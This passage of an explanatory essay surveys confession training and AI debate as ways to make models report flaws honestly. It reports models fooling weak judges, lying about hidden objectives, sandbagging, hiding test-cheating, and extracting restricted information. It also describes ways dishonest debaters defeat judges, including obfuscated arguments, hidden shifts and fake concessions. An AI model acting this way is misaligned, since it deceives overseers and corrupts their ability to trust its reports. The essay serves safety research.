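The same parameters also produce both outputs, so training the confession could still change the answers indirectly. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by training the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is inactive while the model writes its answer.

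### Why honesty might be the easiest way to score

Barak and colleagues expect a model to learn to confess honestly even though the judge that scores confessions, like the grader of the main answer, can be fooled. They explain why with a programming example. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of writing a program that works and a 50 percent chance of writing one that merely tricks the grader, so cheating earns more reward. In its confession, the model could deny cheating, and the judge might accept the denial half the time. The model could instead point to the line of code that tricks the grader. If the judge confirms that admission more than half the time, honesty earns more reward than denial.

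In symbols, let $v$ be the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession and $d$ the probability that it accepts a denial. Honesty has the higher average reward when

$$v > d$$

A denial succeeds when the judge misses the flaw, so $d$ is $1-p$ in the earlier notation. If the judge finds three in ten hidden flaws, it has to accept honest confessions more than 70 percent of the time, and if it finds one in twenty, more than 95 percent.

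$v$ can be close to 1 even when $p$ is close to 0, because checking a fault that has been named is easier than finding a hidden one. Barak and colleagues expect the most flagrant and deliberate misbehavior to be the easiest to confess, because the model can supply the clearest evidence of it.

The judge also doesn't need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved, because it scores the account and the evidence in the report. Developers can therefore request confessions throughout ordinary training instead of building tasks with known traps.

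### A judge that couldn't count

OpenAI tested the argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write texts with an exact number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. One prompt asked for a letter from a famous chef who tries a new sport, in sentences that alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after an opening sentence of 11 words. Labels like this fooled the judge, which caught fewer rule-breaking answers as training went on.

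The same weak model also judged the confessions, but they became more accurate. By the end, the model being trained admitted nearly 100 percent of its failures to follow the word counts. In its confession about the chef's letter, it marked the word-count instruction as not met and wrote that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

This is the best evidence for the argument, but the task suits it well. Even a judge that can't reliably check a whole letter may be able to count one sentence, so $v$ is high. The experiment also lacked a comparison run on the same task without the reward for confessing, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from that reward. Without it, the confessions might have stayed equally accurate or even improved, since a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognizing it.

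Results with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, are similar but don't settle this. Its confessions about word counts also became more honest over 100 training steps, but a program counted the words and rewarded the confessions, so the model had no weak confession judge to fool. The model's confessions stayed honest when a system prompt warned that reviewers reject failed answers. When the prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it confessed to only about 3 percent of its failures.

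### Confessions before and after training

In tests designed to provoke bad behavior, such as hacking, hallucination and scheming, the trained version of GPT-5 Thinking broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in 40 percent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11 percent of its misbehavior.

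Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer, somewhat improved round of training. Another AI judge, which knew what counted as bad behavior in each test, sorted the confessions into five categories. The table shows how each might look for one example of bad behavior, relying on a single study.

| Category | A confession about the congestion argument |
|---|---|
| Admits the behavior and marks an objective as failed | "Adequate evidence for the forecast: not met. It comes from one study." |
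| Mentions the behavior elsewhere | Marks the evidence as adequate but lists the single study under uncertainties |
| Is unsure whether it happened | "I may have relied on too little evidence." |
| Doesn't mention it | Discusses only the clarity of the recommendation |
| Denies it | "Several studies support the forecast." |

When the model had misbehaved, only the top category in the table counted as a good confession. Training increased that category's share, mainly by reducing the confessions in which the model was unsure. When the model hadn't misbehaved, training made little difference, since in most confessions the model already denied the behavior or didn't mention it.

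The results got worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately performing below one's ability. In this test, the model is told that its developers won't deploy it if it scores above 50 percent. After training, the model more often admitted in its confession that it gave wrong answers without explaining that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues inspected the missed cases and judged most of them borderline.

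The missing explanation is more worrying, because wrong answers alone look like ordinary mistakes. In the discussion of their post, Barak, Wu and colleagues agreed that confessions are currently better at revealing what a model did than why. A commenter warned that, in an extreme case, training could make models admit reward hacking but hide other misalignment. Developers might overlook this, because reward hacking interferes with useful work and other misalignment may not. The researchers replied that the result depends partly on how a test defines bad behavior, but they wanted to study the issue further before deploying confessions.

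### More honest or more thorough?

A model's confessions can improve because it stops hiding faults or because it looks harder for them. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well before this training, and checks of its failed confessions from before and after training found no deliberate omissions. If the model wasn't hiding anything in its confessions, training had little dishonesty to correct.

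Greater thoroughness is a likely explanation for the improvement. The judge used in training tended to give higher scores to longer confessions, which mention more possible faults, and false admissions rose slightly on some tests. A different judge with different instructions measured the improvement, so it can't be only that the confessions scored well with the training judge. More thorough confessions are still useful, but they don't show that the method would work on a model that would otherwise lie about its conduct.

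In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) gave GPT-4.1 long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to book conference visitors only on American Airlines flights, even though those flights cost far more. When the researchers asked whether it had a hidden objective, it always lied and said no.

They then trained the model on 770 short conversations about high school subjects. In half of them the model answered wrongly, and in all of them it then said truthfully whether its answer was right. Although none of the conversations involved a secret, the trained model almost always admitted its hidden objectives. When it had none, it falsely admitted one in at most 1 percent of runs. Follow-up questions recovered between 28 and 100 percent of the details, compared with none before the training.

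Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers trained the model only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers themselves. GPT-4.1 already judged such answers correctly about 99 percent of the time, so this training had almost nothing to correct. Training the model only on the wrong answers reduced that accuracy to 72 percent. Learning to admit errors seems to spread to other situations mainly when the model would otherwise have misreported those errors.

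The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues chose difficult questions on which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer. Training it to correctly call those answers false had little effect on its honesty elsewhere. Its honesty improved much more when it was trained to call them true, as it apparently believed.

Part of the effect may come from the model becoming less obedient, because it had to break its secrecy instructions to confess. When a system instruction conflicted with a user's request, the trained model followed the system instruction 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Li and colleagues don't think this was the main cause. They put the hidden objectives in the prompt, and a model might be less able to describe an objective it had picked up in training.

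Researchers at Anthropic obtained a more modest result in 2025 by training a model to report honestly in ordinary conversation. The average honesty rate rose from 27 to 52 percent across five unrelated tests, three of which used models that had learned to lie. The researchers also tried to create a block of output reserved for honest statements, but none of their ways of training it worked better than making the model more honest in general and then asking it to fill in the block. So far, there is better evidence for correcting dishonest reports than for creating a separate place where a model always tells the truth. OpenAI could test its own format by asking for the same confession in an ordinary follow-up question.

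A study of honesty training also needs a version with false labels, or it may credit honesty with an effect that any similar training would have had. In a more recent negative result, *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* trained models on guesses about an author's sex, with true final answers in some versions and false ones in others. The training changed how models answered unrelated questions, including questions about subjects censored in China, but the change was the same whether the final answers were true or false.

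### Small faults as cover for serious ones

A commenter on the post by Barak and colleagues described how a model could score well by confessing only minor issues. Suppose it has tampered with a measurement so subtly that the judge would notice only 0.1 percent of the time. If it explains the tampering, there is a 5 percent chance that the judge won't understand and will mark the confession as inaccurate. A confession that includes the tampering would then pass 95 percent of the time, while one that reports a few minor issues and omits the tampering would pass 99.9 percent of the time.

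The commenter proposed an extra reward for the worst fault that the judge confirms, and thought it would probably work for faults that the judge has more than a 20 percent chance of understanding. At 20 percent, the total reward for such a confession would have to be about five times the ordinary reward. This would again encourage invented flaws, now in the confession, because a model with a flawless answer would earn more by making up a serious fault if the judge believed it more than one time in five.

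Barak and colleagues replied that they were exploring ways to strengthen the judge, such as letting it use more computing power than the model. They were also adding a heavy penalty for leaving tampering or judgment calls out of the report. In their view, a model can't perfectly predict which omissions the judge will miss, so admitting what it did is safer.

Another objection is that the judge may get some faults wrong even after looking carefully. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes training a model on answers that people have labeled true or false. If the people get one label wrong, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the labels, but the rule "say what the labelers believe" does. In the same way, a confession judge that mistakenly accepts one study as enough evidence would mark down a model for admitting that it isn't, and would give full marks to a model that had learned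 to predict the judge's opinion.

The commenters also discussed planting subtle faults in the training tasks, so the judge would know about them and could reward the model for reporting them honestly. A model might then learn to report similar faults that nobody planted, but it might also learn to recognize the planted ones and confess only those.

### When developers act on a confession

Confessions reveal bad behavior without preventing it. Li and colleagues also found that their training didn't significantly change how often the model completed its hidden objectives. A developer who reads thousands of confessions in which a model admits relying on single studies will want to change that.

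A developer can respond to a confession in some ways that don't affect the model's incentive to confess. The developer can send the answer to a person for review or use the confession as a bug report on the training task, as one commenter suggested. If many confessions describe the same way to cheat a test, the developer can fix the test.

Deducting points for admitted faults is riskier. Suppose the developer takes 3 points off the congestion argument whenever the confession reveals the single study, then trains the answer and the confession on their combined score. Before the reward for the confession is added, honesty scores 2.1 points less than denial on average, just as it did with the single score. If the judge accepts honest confessions 95 percent of the time and denials 70 percent of the time, that reward would need to be at least 8.4 points to close the gap.

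The developer could instead apply the deduction only to the answer and keep rewarding the confession for honesty. Hiding the study would then add little to the answer's reward, but training would also favor answers that make the later confession less accurate. For example, the model might call the forecast "well established" in its answer and repeat this when it reviews its own work.

Barak and colleagues anticipate an extreme version of this. They hope to make honest confession a reflex, the way developers could train a model to always write an exclamation mark after "apple". To hide something, a model might then add material to its own context that makes its confession inaccurate. They don't yet know how to prevent this, but think it would be significant progress if models had to do this to cheat.

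Users would also ask released models for confessions. One commenter had extracted restricted information from more than 20 models by asking them to report what they were withholding from the user. Barak and colleagues said that a deployed model should accept a request for a confession only if it comes in a system message. In a confession, the model could still tell the developer that it had refused to share something, and why, without revealing what it was.

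### Reading the reasoning instead

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can search this *chain of thought* for signs of misconduct. It often contains information that the final report leaves out. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 cases in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks where the test conflicted with the specification. In 97 percent of them, the agent's reasoning showed that it recognized the conflict. The agents at least partly disclosed the cheating to the user in 55 percent of cases and explained the conflict clearly in 30 percent. In 34 percent, they knew about it and didn't disclose it.

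These were ordinary reports to users, not confessions, and the models differed widely. But the cases would make good training material, because Li and colleagues' results suggest that training can correct this kind of dishonesty.

Barak and colleagues tested how well a monitor can detect what influenced a model's answer. A monitor given the confession often did worse than one given the chain of thought, though on some tests the confession improved detection. Many of these tests concern subtle influences, such as a hint in the prompt, so a report about broken rules isn't well suited to them. The confession's fixed form also limits what it can reveal, because a model may honestly assess every objective on the list without mentioning a problem that none of them covers. Its reasoning might mention that problem in passing.

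Confessions have an advantage if a model's chain of thought becomes less informative. The confession judge doesn't see it, and confessions remained effective in OpenAI's tests even when the model answered without one. This advantage matters more now than when OpenAI published the method. *GPT-6 Astra* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor.

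A confession can also replace silence with a statement that someone can check. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that specially trained lie detectors barely outperformed ordinary prompted models on new kinds of cases. It also noted that a lie detector assesses only assertions, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false. The silent congestion argument is an example, but if the model states in its confession that the forecast has adequate evidence, it has made an assertion that could be false.

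Both methods depend on an accurate record of what the model did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites an investigation of agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, in which about 7 percent of transcripts contained fake records of tool use. A confession judge that relied on such a transcript could accept a false report or reject a true one.

### Confessing a weak argument

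For the congestion charge, an honest confession might look like this.

> Give a clear recommendation: met.
>
> Support the traffic forecast with adequate evidence: not met. The 18 percent comes from a single study of another city, and my search found no others.
>
> Uncertainties: I assumed that drivers here would respond as drivers there did.

A judge can usually tell more easily whether a model broke an instruction than whether its argument is weak. If the user asked for 12-word sentences, the judge can count the words. But nobody told the model how many studies a forecast needs. The model has to set that standard itself and decide whether its argument meets it, and the judge has to agree with both decisions.

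The table applies the condition $v > d$ to three flaws. All the numbers are invented, and the chances that a denial succeeds follow from the detection rates used earlier.

| Flaw | Judge accepts an honest confession | Judge accepts a denial | Better choice for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An arithmetic slip | 99% | 10% | Confess |
| Reliance on a single study | 95% | 70% | Confess |
| A study of an unrepresentative city | 60% | 95% | Deny |

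The judge can tell from the search results whether the model found only one study. But to decide whether the other city is unrepresentative, the judge would have to know how the two cities differ and how much those differences matter to drivers. Even traffic economists might disagree about that.

The list of uncertainties partly avoids this problem. Barak and colleagues note that training can require a model to raise an issue even when nobody is sure how to resolve it. Their example is an unclear case under a safety policy, where it is hard to say whether the model should refuse but easy to say that it should report the difficulty. In the congestion example, the judge would only have to confirm that the argument assumes drivers will respond alike, without deciding whether they will. If the judge accepted that statement 97 percent of the time, the model would do slightly better by including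 it.

But a judge that rewards coverage would also encourage the model to bury the important assumption in a long list, unless the judge can weigh assumptions by importance.

If the model sincerely considers one good study enough and the judge disagrees, rewarding a confession would teach the model to report the judge's opinion as its own. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such admissions do little for honesty elsewhere. It would be safer to ask for facts about how the model produced the argument, such as which studies it found, which it left out and what it assumed without checking. A judge with access to the search results could verify most of these, and the model could answer truthfully without sharing the judge's standards.

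Questions like these can't expose a mistake that the model hasn't noticed. OpenAI found that almost all failures to confess came from genuine confusion, for example when an instruction was ambiguous or the model hadn't recognized its error. Prompting can help when the model knows how to check its work. Small models made far fewer false claims about their word counts when the prompt told them to number every word before confessing. But few mistakes in an argument are that simple to check. If the model had misread an 18 percent fall in delays as an 18 percent fall in traffic, its confession would probably repeat the error.

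## Debate: leaving an opponent to find the weakness

A second model might find a mistake that the first one missed, especially if it is rewarded for doing so. In debate, two models argue in front of a weaker judge, and each gains by exposing what the other has missed or left out. Graders then don't need to reward either model for admitting flaws in its own argument.

An opponent raises $p$, the chance that a hidden flaw comes to light. If $p$ reached 1, the author would gain nothing by staying silent about the flaw. For that to happen, the opponent must be able to find the flaw and the judge must be able to recognize it once it is pointed out.

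### The original game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that are too hard for a person to judge directly. Two models play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and they then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner, for example the model that gave the most useful true information.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

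Each statement about Alaska and Bali answers the one before it instead of listing everything that matters, so one flaw that a debater can't answer decides the whole debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 and illustrates this with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. It supports the total by claiming that five of them are no greater than 10, and supports that figure by claiming that two of those five are above 5. The judge can check the numbers from 6 to 10, find only one prime, and rule for the other side without counting the rest.

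The method relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as something to test, though they also prove a version of it for ideal debaters. If both sides play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge that can only make quick checks can settle questions far too hard for it to answer alone. In a small experiment, two debaters chose a few pixels from an image of a handwritten digit, and a program acting as the judge had to recognize the digit from those pixels. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, so they had much less freedom than a debater in a policy argument.

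### What an admission is worth to a debater

When only winning counts, a debater gains from admitting a flaw only if the admission improves its chances. Suppose the model arguing for the congestion charge wins 70 percent of debates in which its reliance on one study stays hidden, 30 percent of those in which the opponent exposes it, and 40 percent of those in which the model mentions it first. These numbers are invented. Silence then wins with probability

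$$0.7\,(1-p) + 0.3\,p$$

which is below 0.4 when $p$ is above 0.75. Against an opponent who exposes the study 95 percent of the time, silence wins 32 percent of debates, so the model should bring it up first. With $p = 0.3$, silence wins 58 percent.

The result depends on the 10 percentage points that the model gains by speaking first. If the judge cares about the flaw but not about who mentioned it, a model that admits the flaw wins 30 percent of the time, and silence is at least as good at every value of $p$. Speaking first could help if the model can also rebut the objection, since rebuttals made texts more convincing in the persuasion research described earlier, or if the judge punishes concealment. Barnes and colleagues tell judges that a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it lied or misled. If that rule cut the model's chance of winning after exposure from 30 percent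 to zero, admitting the study would be better than silence whenever $p$ was above about 0.43.

Changing position halfway through hurts a debater much more. If Alice had answered the case for Bali with "Wait, no... Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues would have the judge declare Bob the winner, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. They accept that this rule is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they argue. But they are interested in how models behave at the end of training, when both should already be using their best arguments.

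A debater therefore does best to account for the weakness in its opening answer. Debaters in the original game choose which answer to defend, so the model doesn't have to argue for a citywide charge. It can recommend a six-month trial because the only traffic study comes from another city. An opponent who points out where the study was done then strengthens the case for a trial. The model doesn't have this option if the developer assigns the sides.

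The opening answer is also the only part that users need to see, since Irving and colleagues note that a released model can state its answer without holding the debate. If that answer still recommends a citywide charge and leaves out the study, no opponent will be there to tell the council about it. So debate can improve a model's recommendations without making its answers more candid.

### Rules that let a debater concede

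Barnes and colleagues developed debate rules that include an explicit way to concede. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims and then object to each other's claims. A debater can *cede* an objection, which adds it to the debater's own argument, or *challenge* it. If the debaters challenge any objections, the next round is about one of them. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

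Suppose the opponent objects that the 18 percent forecast comes from a single study of another city. If the model challenges this, the outcome of the debate may depend on a claim that the search results plainly contradict. If it concedes, the judge weighs the case for the charge with that flaw included. To win, a model should therefore concede true objections that its case can survive and challenge false ones.

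This rewards a model for accepting criticism, but not for volunteering a weakness, so the model can wait to see whether the opponent finds the study. If the debaters cede all the objections, the judge is instructed to assume that no other claim has an obvious objection that the judge would accept. If the opponent missed the study, the forecast would then look safer than it is.

Barnes and colleagues tested their rules by running debates on physics puzzles, looking for failures and revising the rules. They wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90 percent of the time within ten minutes. This method is good at finding weak rules, but it doesn't isolate the effect of ceding. The debates did show why free-form debate needed more structure. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from their weakest claims. Even smart, motivated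 judges who spent about an hour on a debate couldn't reliably find the right answer.

Barnes and Christiano's later *Debate update* adds two rules that make it easier to concede. A debater loses a little of its score when it continues to argue a point, so it can score higher by dropping an objection it expects to lose. Debaters can also state probabilities, which the researchers score with a proper scoring rule instead of declaring a winner.

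They give an example of why the scoring has to change. An honest debater correctly says that a claim has a 98 percent chance of being true, and a dishonest one says 99.99 percent. If the judge prefers whoever gave the true outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. Suppose the score is instead the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. The dishonest debater then beats the honest one by about 0.02 points in each of those 98 cases but loses by about 5.3 points in each of the other two, so it ends up almost 9 points behind over 100 claims.

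### When the truth wins

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, work out when the best debating strategy leads to a true answer. They call a debate *truth-promoting* if every answer that wins under optimal play is correct. They then study a simple version of debate in which each statement reveals one fact about the world.

The judge starts with correct background probabilities and updates them perfectly, but will hear only $2N$ facts, $N$ from each debater. Each debater gives a numerical answer and is scored on how much closer it is to the judge's final belief than the other debater's answer. Debaters in this version never lie about a fact, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it.

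If the answer depends on no more than $N$ facts, the debate is truth-promoting. Either debater has room to reveal all of them, whatever the other does, so leaving out an inconvenient fact doesn't help.

Debate can fail badly when the answer depends on even one more fact than a debater can reveal. Suppose the answer is "yes" when an even number of three facts are true, each fact has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each debater can reveal two facts. The debater who benefits from the truth reveals two of the three, and the other reveals only irrelevant facts. The judge still can't tell whether the number of true facts is even, so the judge gives "yes" a 50 percent chance. Both debaters can foresee this, so their best strategy is to answer "50 percent" from the start, although the correct answer is either 0 or 100 percent.

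Stalling also works in ordinary arguments, though few of them depend on whether a count is even. An opponent with room for two objections can mention the single study, but may have no room left to explain why drivers in the other city are different. In Milgrom's model of a buyer with limited attention, the salesman chooses all the facts the buyer sees. Debate lets the other side choose half of them, which is an improvement if that side knows which facts matter.

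### Flaws that neither side can find

Sometimes an opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor. A quick mathematical test shows that it has factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some number $X$ and claims both that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and that it has none above $X$. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number.

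The researchers didn't think this case would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust such arguments. They were more worried that they could build similar arguments for every physics question they had been studying, and they saw no easy way to tell these from honest arguments, which could also be long and depend on every step. Two honest arguments they wrote out already had around 30 steps each, with less than half of the argument expanded.

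They also give a method in formal logic for defending a false claim $F$. The debater picks an unrelated statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "$A$" and "$A$ implies $F$". Exactly one of these is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if it isn't. The debater can split each assertion in the same way, which gives four assertions, only one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and an opponent who picks one at random has less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false one.

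The dishonest debater wins if the rules treat an argument as sound until someone shows where it fails, because the honest debater can only say that there is an error somewhere, which sounds like an empty hedge. Graders using the rubrics described earlier have good reason to ignore vague doubt, but here they would be ignoring the correct answer. If a judge accepted such doubt, however, dishonest debaters could use it against every long, correct argument.

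### Rewarding the right amount of doubt

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) no longer require the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the prover, gives an answer and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and marks the estimate as too high or too low. In the next round, the prover breaks down that subclaim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

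In the last round, let $\hat{p}$ be the estimator's probability, let $y$ be 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $s$ be +1 if the prover says "too low" and −1 if it says "too high". The prover gains

$$s\,(y - \hat{p})$$

and the estimator loses the same amount. The prover can also accept the estimate, in which case neither gains anything.

Suppose the prover defends a false conclusion with ten steps, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Any step the prover picks has a 90 percent chance of being true. The table shows the prover's average reward in a debate with only one such round.

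| Estimator's probability for every step | Prover's best reply | Prover's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Too high" | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | Either | 0 |
| 0.5 | "Too low" | 0.4 |

The estimator does best by reporting exactly as much doubt as the evidence supports. The prover earns 0.1 if the estimator claims certainty because it can't find the flaw, and 0.4 if the estimator exaggerates its doubt to discredit the argument.

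The estimator also has to reconcile giving each of ten steps a 90 percent probability with calling the conclusion false. If the steps could fail independently, all ten would hold with a probability of about 35 percent. The prover could then earn points from the mismatch, because the rules also reward it for predicting the direction of any inconsistency between the estimator's successive answers. But the estimator reports a probability for every combination of true and false steps, as well as for each step. It can report that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This is consistent with a false conclusion, so the estimator loses no points for reporting an error without knowing which step contains it.

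These payoffs can reward a prover for exposing its own flaw. If the prover knew which step was false and the estimator still gave that step 0.9, the prover would earn 0.9 by choosing that step and saying "too high". But it couldn't rely on this for long. In the proof, the estimator can consult the prover's strategy, so anything the prover reveals about the weak step will affect the estimates.

### What the proof assumes

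Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can secure a minimum reward against any estimator, however powerful. They also prove that for any prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power than the prover can, on average, keep the prover's reward close to what it deserves for its share of correct answers.

The first result requires the honest prover to know the answer to every subclaim, and the argument to be *stable*. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion may change with probability at most

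$$\rho\,\epsilon$$

where a small $\rho$ means a stable argument. In their example, two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion depends on what the majority found. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, which gives $\rho = 4$. In an argument with 20 steps that all have to hold, $\rho$ is 20.

Stability doesn't require strong evidence. If a conclusion depends entirely on a single study, it is exactly as likely to be wrong as the study is, so $\rho$ is 1. The estimator can give the study a low probability. Long chains of reasoning, including many arguments in philosophy, are harder because small doubts about each step can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

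The number of debates needed before the models get a useful training signal also depends on $\rho$, growing roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With three rounds, $\rho^d$ is 64 for $\rho = 4$ and 8,000 for $\rho = 20$. The estimator's compute includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for the ten steps in the example. The prover therefore has to break each claim into only a few parts.

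If every argument the prover can find is unstable, the prover loses even when it is right. The researchers prefer this to letting unstable arguments win, because the protocol can't distinguish a correct unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Under this rule, a dishonest prover gains nothing from instability. The researchers suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and their form of debate for the rest.

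The proof also assumes that the person judging the last subclaim is right, and that training brings the models close to their best strategies. Its guarantees hold on average over many questions, not for each debate. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem.

There is little evidence yet on how debate works with real models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report the first complete test. They trained language models with reinforcement learning on long reading tasks with checkable answers. Although they carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, the incentives did not work as intended.

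### A correct verdict with selected evidence

Even when the right side wins, the debaters decide which facts the judge hears. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater could prove that it is by choosing evidence that also points to neglected maintenance. The verdict is correct and each statement is accurate, but the judge also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody debated.

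In the mathematical model used to study this, a prover reports a probability at each step of a long computation. An opponent can stop the debate and ask for a check if a report looks wrong. The reports come from samples, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. A prover can use that tolerance to shift every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact unrelated to the question.

Let $\Delta$ be the size of the shift and $T$ the number of steps. A small enough shift changes the prover's chance of winning by little more than one percentage point. The information that the record reveals about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$ until the fact is fully revealed. The constants in the proof require $\Delta$ to be below about 0.0004, so $\Delta^2 T$ reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. The proof therefore shows that the loophole exists, but not that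 it would matter in a debate of ordinary length.

Holland and colleagues also propose a defense in which the opponent averages the errors over the last $W$ steps and objects if they consistently lean one way. Averaging over 100 steps lets the opponent detect shifts about a tenth as large as it could from a single step. In their theorem, an honest prover still wins at least 60 percent of the time when its claim is true, while a prover whose errors have a detectable shift wins less than 1 percent of the time. The defense requires more work from the verifier and detects only errors that lean steadily in one direction.

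A debater can likewise leave out a weakness that wouldn't change the verdict. Suppose the charge is a good idea even if traffic falls by only 5 percent. An opponent who wants to win has little reason to attack the 18 percent forecast, since the judge would still favor the charge. The judge gives the right verdict, but the council still plans its bus service around a figure from another city.

This extends their argument beyond what they proved. Their theorems measure how much a record reveals about a hidden fact, not how much a debater conceals, and they didn't test language models. In their setup, the opponent can challenge a report only if it is inaccurate. Barnes and Christiano's rules also allow a challenge to the overall impression, because debaters can argue about whether a set of true claims supports the answer. That would help the council if the debaters were asked about the size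 of the effect as well as the recommendation.

### Experiments with and without an opponent

Researchers measure what an opponent adds by comparing debate with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. Consultancy is similar to grading a single argument for a congestion charge.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) summarize the early results. Debates improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, as in a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues. The benefit had not carried over to tests where the debaters knew little or nothing more than the judge, including those of Kenton and colleagues in the same year. This suggests that an opponent would help most with the congestion argument if it could read the search results and the judge couldn't.

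Neither of those 2024 experiments trained models to debate, and an earlier attempt at training had not made judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, with models that learned by debating copies of themselves.

In newer experiments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested strong debaters with weaker judges on code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Pairs above that level included Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as judge. A weaker judge apparently can't make enough use of the opposing debater's objections.

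These comparisons depend on how success is measured. *When does debate help a weak judge?* points out that an unopposed advocate can make a judge more likely to agree with whatever it proposes. If 80 of 100 proposals are correct, a judge who accepts them all is right 80 percent of the time but catches none of the mistakes. The researchers therefore used a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect verdicts. For hidden flaws, the number of bad arguments the judge rejects is the more important result.

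*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* studied the effect of optimizing models harder to win debates. The researchers had a model write several responses and kept the one that did best with the judge, without training the debaters. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the tasks were programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Choosing the best of ten responses raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent. In some settings this also favored answers that merely fooled the judge, but more rounds of debate reduced the problem.

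Selecting the best arguments for both the author and the critic worked about as well as selecting them only for the author and leaving the critic unchanged. Most of the benefit therefore came from having to survive criticism, not from the critic improving along with the author. If this also holds in training, a developer could get much of the value of debate from a fixed critic, which would take less compute. But a fixed critic would keep missing the same kinds of flaws, and a model with enough training could learn to write arguments with only those flaws.

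The clearest evidence about training comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind. Models learned to solve mathematics problems with an AI judge as the grader. In the first version, the judge scored each solution directly. Scores kept rising, but accuracy soon peaked and then fell because the model had learned to fool the judge. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided, accuracy rose higher than in the first version and then leveled off.

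When each method is compared at its peak, debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. For example, if those two methods had peaked at 60 and 80 percent, debate would have peaked at about 69 percent.

Bob's behavior was less encouraging. Bob pointed out real mistakes, but it also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early experiments that didn't limit the length of its visible replies, Bob learned to fool the judge, and accuracy collapsed. Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited the length, but they acknowledge that this may also keep Bob from explaining subtle flaws. Critics in other training runs have learned to fake a concession by agreeing that a solution looks correct and then attacking it in the last turn, when its author can no longer reply.

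Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they keep only Alice's first answer when training is over. But a dishonest critic can weaken the incentive for candor. If Bob can persuade the judge that a sound argument is flawed, Alice may lose points even when she has nothing to admit, and she gains less by repairing a flaw instead of leaving it in. She may also learn to answer likely accusations in advance instead of naming the flaw she judges most serious.

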